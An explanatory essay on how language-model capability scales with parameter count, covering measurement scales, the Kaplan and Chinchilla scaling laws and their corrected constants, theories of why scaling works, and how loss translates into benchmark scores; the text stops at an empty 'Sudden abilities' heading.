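# Model size, capability and speed: are smaller language models proportionally dumber?

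## What it would mean for a small model to be proportionally dumber

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its size is usually measured by its parameter count, N, which is the number of numerical weights that training adjusts. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Researchers Care About Small Language Models?*, from March 2025, put small models at up to about 10 billion parameters and the latest large ones at hundreds of billions. Larger models generally give better answers and cost more to train and run. If capability were proportional to size, a model with a tenth of the parameters would be a tenth as capable.

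People who work with these models mostly deny that small models are proportionally dumber. In a July 2025 blog post, *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke wrote that halving a model's size, if done right, leaves it "90% as smart" rather than "half as smart". His example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which has about 175 billion parameters. By his figures, it scored about 44% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, while a Google model that he calls Gemma 3B, 58 times smaller, scored about 65%.

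The example shows that a small model can beat a much larger one, but five years of improvements in training methods separate the two, so we can't use it to estimate how much capability a model loses when its size is halved. One of those methods is distillation, in which a small model learns from a large model's full set of probabilities for the next word instead of from the text alone. Distillation is part of what Goedecke means by doing it right. The post gives no measurement for the 90% figure.

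The answer affects who will have access to advanced AI. In a slide deck, Thompson, who directs the MIT FutureTech research group, describes two possible futures. If only big models have advanced capabilities, a few companies or countries dominate. If small models have them too, the technology spreads widely, including to poorer countries and cybercriminals.

### Parameters, tokens and arithmetic

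A token is a word or a fragment of one. During training, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. The loss is the average error in these predictions, so lower is better. The error on each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, in units called nats. A model that gives the right token a 5% chance has a loss of about 3 nats on that token, and one that gives it a 13.5% chance has a loss of about 2 nats.

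A dense model uses all its parameters to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel blocks, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. Its size can therefore be measured by total parameters or by active parameters, the ones used for each token. Simon Willison (2026), a developer who tracks model releases, gives both counts for two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones, while V4-Flash has 284 billion total and 13 billion active. Flash is 5.6 times smaller by total parameters but 3.8 times smaller by active parameters, so a claim that one model is "a tenth of the size" of another needs to specify which count it uses.

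*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave two rules of thumb for estimating compute from model size. Inference, which means running a finished model, takes about 2N operations per token for a dense model with N weights, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how each weight should change and takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass used in inference. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for a training set of D tokens.

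So a dense model with 10 billion parameters needs about 6 × 10²² operations to train on a trillion tokens, and about 2 × 10¹³ to write a thousand-token answer. A model with 100 billion parameters needs ten times as many for each. For a mixture-of-experts model, N in both rules is the number of active parameters.

In these rules, Kaplan and colleagues leave out the table that turns tokens into numbers and a term for attention, the step in which the model uses information from earlier text. The attention term grows with the length of that text. Its ratio to 2N is the number of tokens in the context divided by twelve times the model's width (the number of values that represent each token inside the model). The term hardly mattered at the 1,024-token contexts they used. In a model 8,000 values wide with standard attention, it equals 2N at about 96,000 tokens, a length that a long document or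 an agent's work log can reach.

None of this arithmetic measures how good the answers are. Researchers mostly measure that with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They report accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right in one attempt. A related measure, pass@k or coverage, is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct.

### "Half as smart" on which scale?

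You can call one thing half of another only on a scale with a true zero, such as length. Celsius has no true zero, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C (in kelvin the ratio is 1.04). IQ has none either. Testers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, and a person who scores 140 is not twice as clever as one who scores 70. Measurement theorists call a scale with a true zero a ratio scale, and one with meaningful differences but no true zero an interval scale.

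Loss looks promising for this comparison because it has both a unit and a zero, though few users care about it for its own sake. Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the parameters leaves the loss at about 0.95 of what it was, which is far from proportional. But no model can reach zero loss, because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable. Suppose two models have losses of 2.1 and 2.0 nats, and 1.7 nats of each come from this unpredictability. The raw losses differ by 5%, but the reducible losses, the parts that more parameters or data could remove, are 0.4 and 0.3, so the first is a third larger.

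Accuracy also has a zero, but its ratios are harder to interpret because they depend on whether one counts correct answers or mistakes. If two models score 90% and 95% on a test, the larger one gets 1.06 times as many questions right, so the smaller looks about 95% as good. But the smaller one makes twice as many mistakes, and somebody who has to find and fix them could fairly call it half as good. Statisticians often prefer a third measure, the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The two models' log-odds are 2.20 and 2.94, a gap of about 0.75.

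Now keep that gap fixed and change the difficulty of the test:

| Test | Smaller model | Larger model | Ratio of successes | Ratio of errors | Gap in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 90% | 95% | 1.06 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| Middling | 50% | 68% | 1.36 | 1.6 | 0.75 |
| Hard | 10% | 19% | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.75 |

The smaller model does nearly as well as the larger one on the easy test but solves about half as many problems on the hard one, so the ratio of their scores depends on the test.

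Log-odds do not give a meaningful ratio of ability either, because they are zero at 50% accuracy, not at zero ability. Goedecke quotes MMLU scores of 65% and 44%, a ratio of 1.5. MMLU offers four options per question, so blind guessing earns 25%. Above that floor, the scores are 40 and 19 points, a ratio of 2.1. In log-odds they are +0.62 and −0.24, so their ratio is negative, which is meaningless.

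Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, also object that an average score depends on the mix of questions. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, got 62% of a set of science questions right. If the testers had repeated the hardest questions 500 times, its average would have dropped below 40% with no change in the model.

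The natural fix is to pool many benchmarks and estimate one capability number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. The fit puts all the models on one scale, but the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding the same constant to every C and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does multiplying every C and D by a constant while dividing the slopes by it. Ho and colleagues therefore chose to set zero at the difficulty of an old benchmark called WinoGrande.

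In their results, OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 1.77 and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini scores 1.66. (OpenAI has not published the size of either.) Dividing the scores makes the mini model 94% as capable, close to Goedecke's figure. But the scale fits the data exactly as well if its zero is moved up to the original GPT-4's score of 1.60. The two models then score 0.17 and 0.06, which makes the mini model about a third as capable.

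The research group Epoch AI publishes an index built by the same method. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On that scale, the same gap makes the mini model 97% or 98% as capable as the larger one. Ho and colleagues also offer a way to convert capability into the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time. By that conversion, the mini model can complete tasks about two-thirds as long.

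Changing the zero and unit of a capability scale doesn't affect how one gap compares with another. Ho and colleagues say that a score of 2.6 is hard to interpret by itself, and suggest counting in jumps from GPT-4 to GPT-5; o1-mini is about half a jump above GPT-4. This is sensible, and enough for many purposes. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a price index for AI services on a capability scale with "an arbitrary origin and unit", and the index is the same whichever origin and unit are chosen. However, a claim that one model is 90% as smart as another does depend on that choice.

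Judges' ratings provide even less support for a claim of proportion. An answer rated 8 out of 10 is better than one rated 4, but the step from 4 to 5 need not equal the step from 7 to 8. Leaderboards routinely treat the steps as equal, according to *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), and collecting more ratings does not correct the error.

Another problem is that a capability score may partly measure model size, which would make it a poor way to test how size affects capability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) examined statistical methods that reduce many benchmark results to a few underlying factors, and found a dominant factor that appears to be a proxy for model scale.

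Zhou and colleagues tried to build a true ratio scale. Their rubrics rate how much a question demands of 18 abilities and knowledge areas, starting from zero for no demand. They define a model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time, so adding harder questions to the test barely changes the result. They want level 6 to mean twice the demand of level 3, but they also set the levels so that roughly one person in 100 can answer a level-3 question and one in 100,000 can answer a level-6 question. A level-6 question could therefore be described as either twice as hard as a level-3 question or a thousand times as hard.

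The newest attempt, *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026), has the same ambiguity. It measures difficulty in bits. Each question is a sequence to continue, and its difficulty is the information needed to describe the underlying pattern to a reference language model, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens that model uses to carry the pattern out. The measure works fairly well, since success fell as the bits rose across twelve models, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The scale has a true zero, so ratios can be calculated, but each extra bit doubles the search needed to find the pattern. A model with an ability of 200 bits can therefore be described either as twice as able as one with 100 bits or as able to do 2¹⁰⁰ times as much search. The test also covers only one family of puzzles, and its bits depend on the reference model.

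So we can't judge whether a small model is "proportionally dumber" until someone specifies the task and the measure. Goedecke's 90% is best read as a report that small models feel close to large ones on the things he uses them for. That may well be right, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, made much the same claim when he told Quanta Magazine that an 8-billion-parameter model is pretty good for a lot of tasks.

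### One large answer or several small ones

Model size affects computation and speed as well as capability. The arithmetic per token is proportional to size. By the 2N rule, a dense model with a tenth of the parameters does a tenth of the work. Speed, the time a user waits for each token, follows size more loosely because it also depends on the hardware and on how many requests the server handles together.

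Comparing models by computation avoids the need for a scale of intelligence. One answer from a model with 100 billion parameters takes as much arithmetic as ten answers of the same length from a model with 10 billion. For a given task, we can therefore measure how many attempts the small model needs to match the large model's chance of producing a correct answer in one attempt. Unlike a score for intelligence, a number of attempts has a clear zero. The small model uses less computation than the large one if four attempts are enough, and more if it needs forty. On some tasks, no number of attempts is enough.

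How many attempts by a small model are worth one by a large model depends partly on whether anything can pick out the right answer. A programmer can run tests on ten versions of a function, but someone who asks for legal advice ten times has no way to rank the answers. It also depends on why the small model fails. Across 15 models, Zhou and colleagues found that scores on the knowledge scales depended mostly on model size, while reasoning scores were higher in models that work through a problem at length before answering. Another attempt may avoid a slip in reasoning, but it won't supply a fact the model never stored.

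## Training experiments: how prediction error falls with size, and why

To isolate the effect of size, researchers train a series of models from scratch with the same recipe, varying only the number of parameters and the amount of text, and record each model's loss. They then fit a curve, called a scaling law, to the results. The two best-known laws date from 2020 and 2022, and later work has revised both.

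### The 2020 law: 5% for each halving

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, in amounts from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. As long as neither the text nor the length of training held a model back, its loss followed a power law, a relation in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by another fixed factor:

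L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³ that depends on the program that cuts the text into tokens. Halving N multiplies the loss by 2^0.076, or about 1.05, and a model with a tenth of the parameters has a loss 19% higher. Halving the loss would require about 9,000 times as many parameters.

The arrangement of the parameters hardly affected the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a model with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters. The gains from size also appeared on kinds of text that differed from the training data, although the loss there was higher by a roughly constant amount.

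The formula can't hold at every size, because it implies that the loss falls towards zero as models grow. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the curve must flatten eventually, but they saw no sign of flattening in the models they had trained.

### The 2022 law: a floor and two penalties

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, described a larger experiment at DeepMind. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final losses with a formula of three terms:

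L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, so it measures how unpredictable the text is. A/N^α is the extra loss that a model with N parameters would have even after perfect training. B/D^β is the extra loss from stopping after D tokens. The last two terms make up the reducible loss. The paper gives E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

Here is what those constants give for two models that each train on 1.4 trillion tokens:

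| Term, in nats | 70 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpredictable text (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Limited size (A/N^α) | 0.083 | 0.183 |
| Limited training (B/D^β) | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 2.04 |

The smaller model's total loss is 5% higher, a low figure mostly because both totals include the 1.69 nats that no model could remove. Its reducible loss is 40% higher (0.346 nats against 0.247), and the size term alone is 2.2 times as large. All of these ratios describe the same gap of 0.1 nats. The large model typically gives the right token a 14.4% chance, and the small one 13.1% (these are geometric means). None of these figures measures how many more questions the large model would answer correctly.

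Under Kaplan's law, cutting a model's size tenfold raises the loss by 19%, nearly four times as much as under Hoffmann's formula. Most of the disagreement comes from the floor in Hoffmann's formula, the part of the loss that no increase in model size can remove. In that formula, with unlimited text, halving a model of 1 billion parameters raises the loss by about 5%, as Kaplan found for models of roughly that size. Halving a model of 70 billion raises it by only about 1%, because the larger model has much less reducible loss left.

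### Checking the constants

Hoffmann's constants turned out to be slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024) tried to repeat the fit. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered it from a published chart, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. The published formula was a poor fit for the 240 runs they recovered.

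There were two causes. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the training term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Hoffmann's group had also averaged the fitting errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop before it reached the best values. One of the original authors later confirmed this. The paper's margins of error had been a clue, since they were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

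The new constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. The standard error on each exponent is about 0.02. A separate fit exists for C4, another collection of web text: *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) forced the two exponents to be equal and arrived at 0.353. The comparison between 70 and 7 billion parameters comes out as follows under each set of constants:

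| Constants | E | Loss at 70 billion | Loss at 7 billion | Rise in total loss | Rise in reducible loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 1.94 | 2.04 | 5% | 40% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.69 | 1.92 | 2.02 | 5% | 44% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 1.97 | 2.07 | 5% | 64% |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 1.87 | 2.02 | 2.12 | 5% | 63% |

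The gap is about 0.1 nats in every row, and the rise in total loss is always about 5%. The rise in a small model's reducible loss, given as "40% more" or "64% more", is much less certain because it depends on the value chosen for the floor, E, which nobody can observe directly.

Even the 0.1 is an extrapolation, since the largest model in the fit had 16 billion parameters. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested this kind of extrapolation by fitting the formula to the runs in Hoffmann's data that used less compute and predicting the ones that used more. The formula described the full dataset well, but its predictions got worse as the gap in compute between the fitted and predicted runs widened.

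### Compute-optimal training

Training takes about 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text. A model that is too big for the budget is trained on too little text, and one that is too small lacks the capacity to learn more from the text. The compute-optimal model has the lowest loss for the budget.

Kaplan's group concluded that developers should use most of any extra compute to make the model bigger. With ten times the compute, they should make the model 5.5 times as big and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. The large models of the next two years followed that pattern. GPT-3 and DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher were both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

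Hoffmann and colleagues reached a different answer using three methods. First, they trained models of fixed size for different lengths of time and picked the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each, and found that loss was lowest at a clear best size. Third, they used the formula above. All three methods implied that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute should go to a model with roughly three times as many parameters, trained on roughly three times as many tokens.

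"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested whether a smaller model trained on more data could beat a larger one for about the same compute. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks although it was a quarter of the size. The paper's formula for prediction error explains why by adding one term for model size and another for the amount of training data. Using the published constants, the size term is 0.05 nats for Gopher and 0.08 for Chinchilla, while the data term is 0.25 for Gopher and 0.16 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla's smaller size therefore adds 0.03 nats of error, but its extra training data removes about 0.09.

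Part of Kaplan's error came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers normally lower it gradually over a run, and a model does best when the decline ends as training ends. Kaplan's group used one schedule length for all runs. A loss measured partway through such a run is too high, because the learning rate hasn't fallen as far as it would have in a run planned to end there. Hoffmann's group thought that this had biased the result towards larger models. Hoffmann's group also included the table that turns tokens into numbers when counting parameters, while Kaplan's left it out. The table is a small part of a large model but a substantial part of a tiny one, and many of Kaplan's models were tiny.

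*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best ratio of tokens to parameters grows as C^((α−β)/(α+β)), where C is the training compute. If the exponents α and β are nearly equal, the ratio barely changes with compute, which is why people can quote a single rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann's faulty fit implied about 70, which contradicted the 20 that the same group used for Chinchilla. Besiroglu and colleagues resolved the contradiction with constants that also give about 20.

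### Overtraining, and what more text can't fix

The compute-optimal model has the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but this leaves out the cost of running the model after training. Larger models cost more to run, so a developer who expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained on more text than the rule recommends. Researchers call this overtraining, and Meta trained its LLaMA models this way. The extra text still lowers the loss, but by less than using the same training compute on a bigger model would have.

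Besiroglu's constants let us work out the price. Start from a compute-optimal model and ask what a smaller one needs in order to reach the same loss:

| Size, relative to compute-optimal | Tokens needed | Training compute needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One half | 2.5 times as many | 1.26 times as much |
| One quarter | 18 times as many | 4.5 times as much |
| Below about 15% | No amount is enough | – |

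Halving a model's size is worth the extra training for any model that will see much use. The extra training needed then rises steeply with further cuts in size, because more text shrinks only the training term, B/D^β. That term can't go below zero, so more text can make up for only a limited reduction in size.

The pair of models from before shows the limit. With 7 billion parameters, the size term is 0.182 nats by the new constants. The entire reducible loss of the 70-billion model is 0.157. So the small model could read text forever and still not catch up. By Hoffmann's published constants it could, after about 40 trillion tokens and nearly three times the large model's training compute. Before rounding, the same constants put the figure above 100 trillion. The constants disagree here by only a few hundredths of a nat, so I would not call a tenfold gap impossible to close on this evidence.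 (It is expensive on all of them.)

All of this assumes one recipe, so a newer small model can overtake an older large one without contradicting these laws.

### Skills in order of usefulness

Fitting a curve to training results doesn't explain why the curve has that shape. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that, according to theory for simple two-layer networks, the size term should fall in proportion to 1/N^0.5, but they found a slower decline.

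Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that prediction draws on a very long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a given quantum or lacks it. Some are useful all the time, such as basic grammar, and others help with one sentence in a billion. The argument then runs like this:

1. Rank the quanta by how often a prediction needs them, and suppose that the frequency of the k-th falls as k^−(α+1).
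2. Training teaches the most frequent ones first, because they reduce the loss most. A model that has learned n of them lacks everything from rank n+1 onwards.
3. Its reducible loss is proportional to how often a prediction needs one of the missing quanta. Adding up the frequencies beyond rank n gives a total that falls as n^−α.
4. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and so the reducible loss falls as N^−α.

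By this account, a model with a tenth of the parameters has a tenth of the skills. The skills it lacks are the least useful ones, so with α at 0.34 its size penalty is only 2.2 times as large. Such a model is proportionally dumber if you count its skills, but not if you weight them by use.

The first test of the idea used an artificial task built to match it. The task had 500 puzzles, and each was to work out whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Some puzzles came up far more often than others. Small networks learned the common puzzles, and larger ones learned the rarer ones as well. Each puzzle went from unsolved to solved quite suddenly, at a network size that varied from puzzle to puzzle, but the average loss fell smoothly as a power law. This shows that the mechanism can produce a power law, but not that language has the structure the mechanism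 requires.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tested its theory on language using Pythia, a series of open models all trained on the same text. Across the six smallest models, the loss fell with size with an exponent of 0.083, close to Kaplan's 0.076, but the seventh and largest model didn't fit the trend. On some tokens the loss dropped abruptly at one size, as the theory requires, but on most it improved at several sizes. The paper suggests that predicting these tokens takes several quanta (the theory's discrete skills) at once, which is plausible but makes the theory harder to refute. It also grouped Pythia's predictions into apparent skills automatically, and tentatively found that the frequencies of these skills follow roughly the right power law.

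*Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version. It also ranks patterns by frequency and treats learning as a frontier that moves down the list, with nearly everything above it learned and nearly everything below it unlearned. The frontier moves as N^γ, where N is the number of parameters and γ measures how efficiently the network uses them. Because γ can be less than 1, the frontier need not move in proportion to size. In experiments with 1,000 artificial tokens, the frontier was sharp and moved as N^0.53, so a network with ten times the parameters learned about 3.4 times as many patterns. The paper includes no tests on natural language.

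### Why storage grows faster than the loss falls

Direct measurements of memory seem at first to contradict this. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented facts, each with a subject, an attribute and a value, and measured how much information the models could recall. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter, even with their weights rounded to 8 bits each. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which by their estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together.

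*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that other studies agree that capacity is proportional to size. Morris and colleagues (2025) put the figure at about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models. They measured how much of its training data a model memorises, as opposed to the general patterns it learns, so their figure and the 2-bit figure don't measure quite the same thing. Lu and colleagues (2024) also found that the number of stored facts grows in proportion to parameters. They estimated that memorising all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

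So ten times the parameters hold ten times the facts, but they cut the size term in the loss only by a factor of 2.2. The two findings are compatible because the extra facts are rarer. Suppose that facts follow the frequency rule of Michaud and colleagues with α = 0.34, and that a model learns them strictly in order:

| Facts stored | Occasions on which the needed fact is missing |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 3.6% |
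| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 0.76% |
| 10 million | 0.35% |

Going from 100,000 facts to a million adds 900,000 facts and covers another 0.9% of occasions. Going from a million to 10 million adds 9 million facts and covers another 0.4%. Each fact added in the second step increases coverage by about a twentieth as much as each fact added in the first.

The numbers are only an illustration, but they show how a small gap in average loss can hide a large difference in what two models know. The model with 100,000 facts does almost as well as the one with a million on ordinary text, because the same common facts keep coming up. On a quiz about the 900,000 facts it never stored, it would fail completely.

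### Too many features in too little space

A different explanation starts from the width of the model, the number of values that represent each token. A model needs to keep track of many features of a text, such as whether it is in French or whether a quotation is still open, and there are many more of these features than values. The model can represent them through superposition, in which each feature has its own direction in the space of those values and the directions overlap. Because they overlap, reading one feature also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference.

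*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu et al., 2025) studies this in a toy model and finds two regimes. In weak superposition, the model represents only the most frequent features and drops the rest. Its loss is then the total frequency of the dropped features, much as in the quantization model, and it follows a power law only if the frequencies do. In strong superposition, the model represents nearly all the features, but their directions overlap, and the resulting interference causes the loss. If the directions are spread roughly evenly through the space, the average squared overlap between two of them is 1/m, where m is the model's width. The loss also falls as 1/m, so doubling the width halves it.

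They then compared open language models of different widths. The loss fell as width m increased, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, near the predicted 1. Kaplan's count makes the number of parameters, N, proportional to the number of layers times the square of the width. If developers add layers in proportion to width, N grows as the cube of the width, so a loss proportional to 1/m is proportional to N^−0.33. This is very close to the exponents of 0.34 and 0.35 in the fits above.

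The match is impressive, but a review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), cautions that the supporting measurements concern the last part of the network, which turns its internal values into predictions, and don't identify what drives the loss elsewhere. A better test would change the network's width or the frequencies of the features and check whether the measured interference predicts the change in loss.

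I see a further difficulty in Kaplan's experiments on model shape. A 6-layer model 4,288 values wide and a 48-layer model 1,600 values wide had losses within 3% of each other. If width alone set the reducible loss, the wider model should have had a much lower loss. Depth must also remove some error, and the argument about overlapping directions doesn't account for this.

### The shape of the data

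Zou and colleagues mention an older line of theory that began with Sharma and Kaplan in 2020. It treats every possible context as a point in a space, where nearby points call for similar predictions. The space has one dimension for each independent way in which contexts vary. A model divides this space into regions and learns a simple rule for each, and more parameters allow more regions. Halving the width of every region takes 4 times as many regions in two dimensions and 4,096 times as many in twelve. In this theory, adding parameters brings diminishing returns because the space is so large.

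In Sharma and Kaplan's theory, the exponent is about 4/d, where d is the dimension of the data, and they checked this on artificial tasks whose dimension they could set. The test is harder to interpret for language, where an exponent of 0.34 would imply about 12 dimensions and Kaplan's 0.076 would imply more than 50. Zou and colleagues object that theories of this kind treat the data as smooth, when natural data consist of distinct items, a few common and very many rare.

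None of these theories calculates the exponent from measurements of real text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) write in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that no earlier theory could do this for any modern language model. They calculated the exponent for the amount of training text from two measurable properties: how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how fast the next token becomes more predictable as the model sees more of the preceding text. Their formula has no adjustable parameters and matched the losses of models they trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. It applies only when the amount of training text is what limits performance. Nobody has done the same for the exponent of N, which matters most for comparing a small model with a large one.

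### Where the theories disagree

The theories predict different weaknesses in a small model. If models learn skills in order of frequency, a small model does common things as well as a large one and can't do rare things at all. If strong superposition holds, it does nearly everything, but slightly less reliably. The Pythia results don't show which is right, because steady improvement on most tokens could come from learning several skills one by one or from a gradual decrease in interference.

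They also differ on how the exponent for size relates to the exponent for text. In the quantization model, a skill must appear some minimum number of times in the training data before the model learns it, so if the size exponent is α, the data exponent is α/(α+1). An α of 0.34 gives 0.25, not far from Hoffmann's published 0.28. The correction by Besiroglu and colleagues raised the data exponent to 0.37, while the theory now predicts 0.26, which is too low by more than five times the standard error of 0.02. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the quantization model predicts the size exponent well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. It also proposes the Domino model, in which those two exponents are equal. This model fits published results better, though the paper doesn't present it as a full description of scaling.

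Zou and colleagues can match the corrected constants by setting γ to about 0.6. But then the number of learned patterns grows more slowly than the number of parameters, while the memory experiments found that the number of stored facts grows in proportion to the parameters. Both could be true if language patterns take up room differently from facts, but nobody has shown that they do.

The last disagreement affects how much a given cut in size raises the loss. Hoffmann's formula adds the size term to the training term, so going from 70 to 7 billion parameters raises the loss by 0.1 nats however much text there is. Zou and colleagues argue that whichever limit is tightest sets the loss. On that view, a developer who is short of text can shrink the model with almost no increase in loss until size becomes the tighter limit. They use the same idea to reconcile the two laws. Kaplan's describes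 training with plentiful text, where the number of training steps is the limit, and Hoffmann's describes training where text is the limit. Hoffmann instead attributes the difference to the learning-rate schedule, which would make Kaplan's result partly a mistake.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the quantization model to argue for a middle position, in which parameters and distinct text jointly limit how many skills a model can learn. Repeating the same text adds no rare skills that the text didn't already contain. When distinct text is scarce, a large model therefore has only a small lead over a small one, and the lead grows with the supply of new text.

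## Task tests: how lower error turns into ability

According to the scaling laws in the previous section, a model with 7 billion parameters has a loss about 0.1 nats higher than one with 70 billion trained on the same text. To find out what the smaller model can't do, we also need to know how a model's score on a task depends on its loss.

### An S-shaped curve

Researchers usually describe this relation with a sigmoid, a curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, give the common formula for a model's score y on a task:

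y = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

L is the average loss on text that was not in the training set. The score from blind guessing is b, and a is the most a model can add to it. L₀ is the loss at which a model has gained half of a. The value of k sets how steeply the score changes with loss, and it is negative because a higher loss means a lower score. Researchers fit a, b, k and L₀ separately for each task.

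Suppose a test has four options per question, so that guessing earns 25%, and suppose that k is −10 per nat. That value is invented, but it gives the curve a realistic shape. Two models 0.1 nats apart would then score as follows:

| Test | Smaller model | Larger model | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Much too hard for both | 25.5% | 26.3% | 0.8 |
| Midpoint halfway between their losses | 53.3% | 71.7% | 18.4 |
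| Very easy for both | 98.7% | 99.5% | 0.8 |

The same difference in loss corresponds to a gap of 18 points on one test and less than one point on the others. If a small model and a large one tie on a benchmark, the benchmark may be too easy or too hard to separate them.

The curve fits best when L is the loss on the task's own answers. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, used models they had trained to fit a sigmoid that predicts MMLU accuracy from that loss. The sigmoid also predicted the accuracy of models from three other families, which they had left out of the fit.

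The formula fits less well when it uses average loss on general text. Hu and colleagues tested it on 66 tasks and found an average error of 3.56 percentage points, even though they supplied the true loss for every prediction. They then trained a small neural network to make the same predictions from a model's early scores and the probabilities the model gave to each of 256,000 words of text. Its error was 1.99 points. A version given only the average probability did worse, which suggests that averaging discards useful information. For example, two models can have the same average loss when one is very bad at predicting a few words and the other is slightly bad at predicting all of them.

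On MMLU the sigmoid's error was 3.6 points, hardly better than the 3.9 points from predicting the average score every time. Many of the models had a billion parameters or fewer, so they were probably on the flat part of the MMLU curve, where scores vary little with model size.

### Same data, same loss, similar ability

If loss fully determined the score, size would matter only because it changes the loss. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs on the Line* with over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They changed one ingredient at a time and plotted each model's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to tests such as MMLU. Changing the training text moved the models onto a clearly different curve, but changing their size did not. Replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different kind of network, barely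 moved them.

If a small model and a large one learn from text in the same dataset and reach the same loss, they should do about equally well on the tests, although the small model needs more of the text to reach that loss.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this the perplexity-capability correspondence (perplexity is another way of stating loss). They mostly adopt it from Mayilvahanan's group, but add a small check with accuracy in place of loss. On several easy tests, including a set of school science questions, models of two designs followed the same trend. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports the same for average accuracy on five tests, across model sizes and several ways of stretching a limited supply of text.

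There is some older evidence against it. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) compared models of different sizes at equal loss on three artificial datasets, and the larger ones did better by 6.9%, 4.5% and 2.0%. However, the experiment scored a simple classifier trained on the models' internal values, not the models' own answers, so the larger models may have held information in a more usable form without predicting text any better.

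The correspondence between loss and task scores also fails when the training text differs, as Mayilvahanan's results imply it should. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) describes two series of models with the same architecture but very different training data. Models with the same loss scored differently on various tasks. A recent small model can therefore beat an old large one, partly because its developers chose text that covers more of what the tests measure.

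### Sudden abilities

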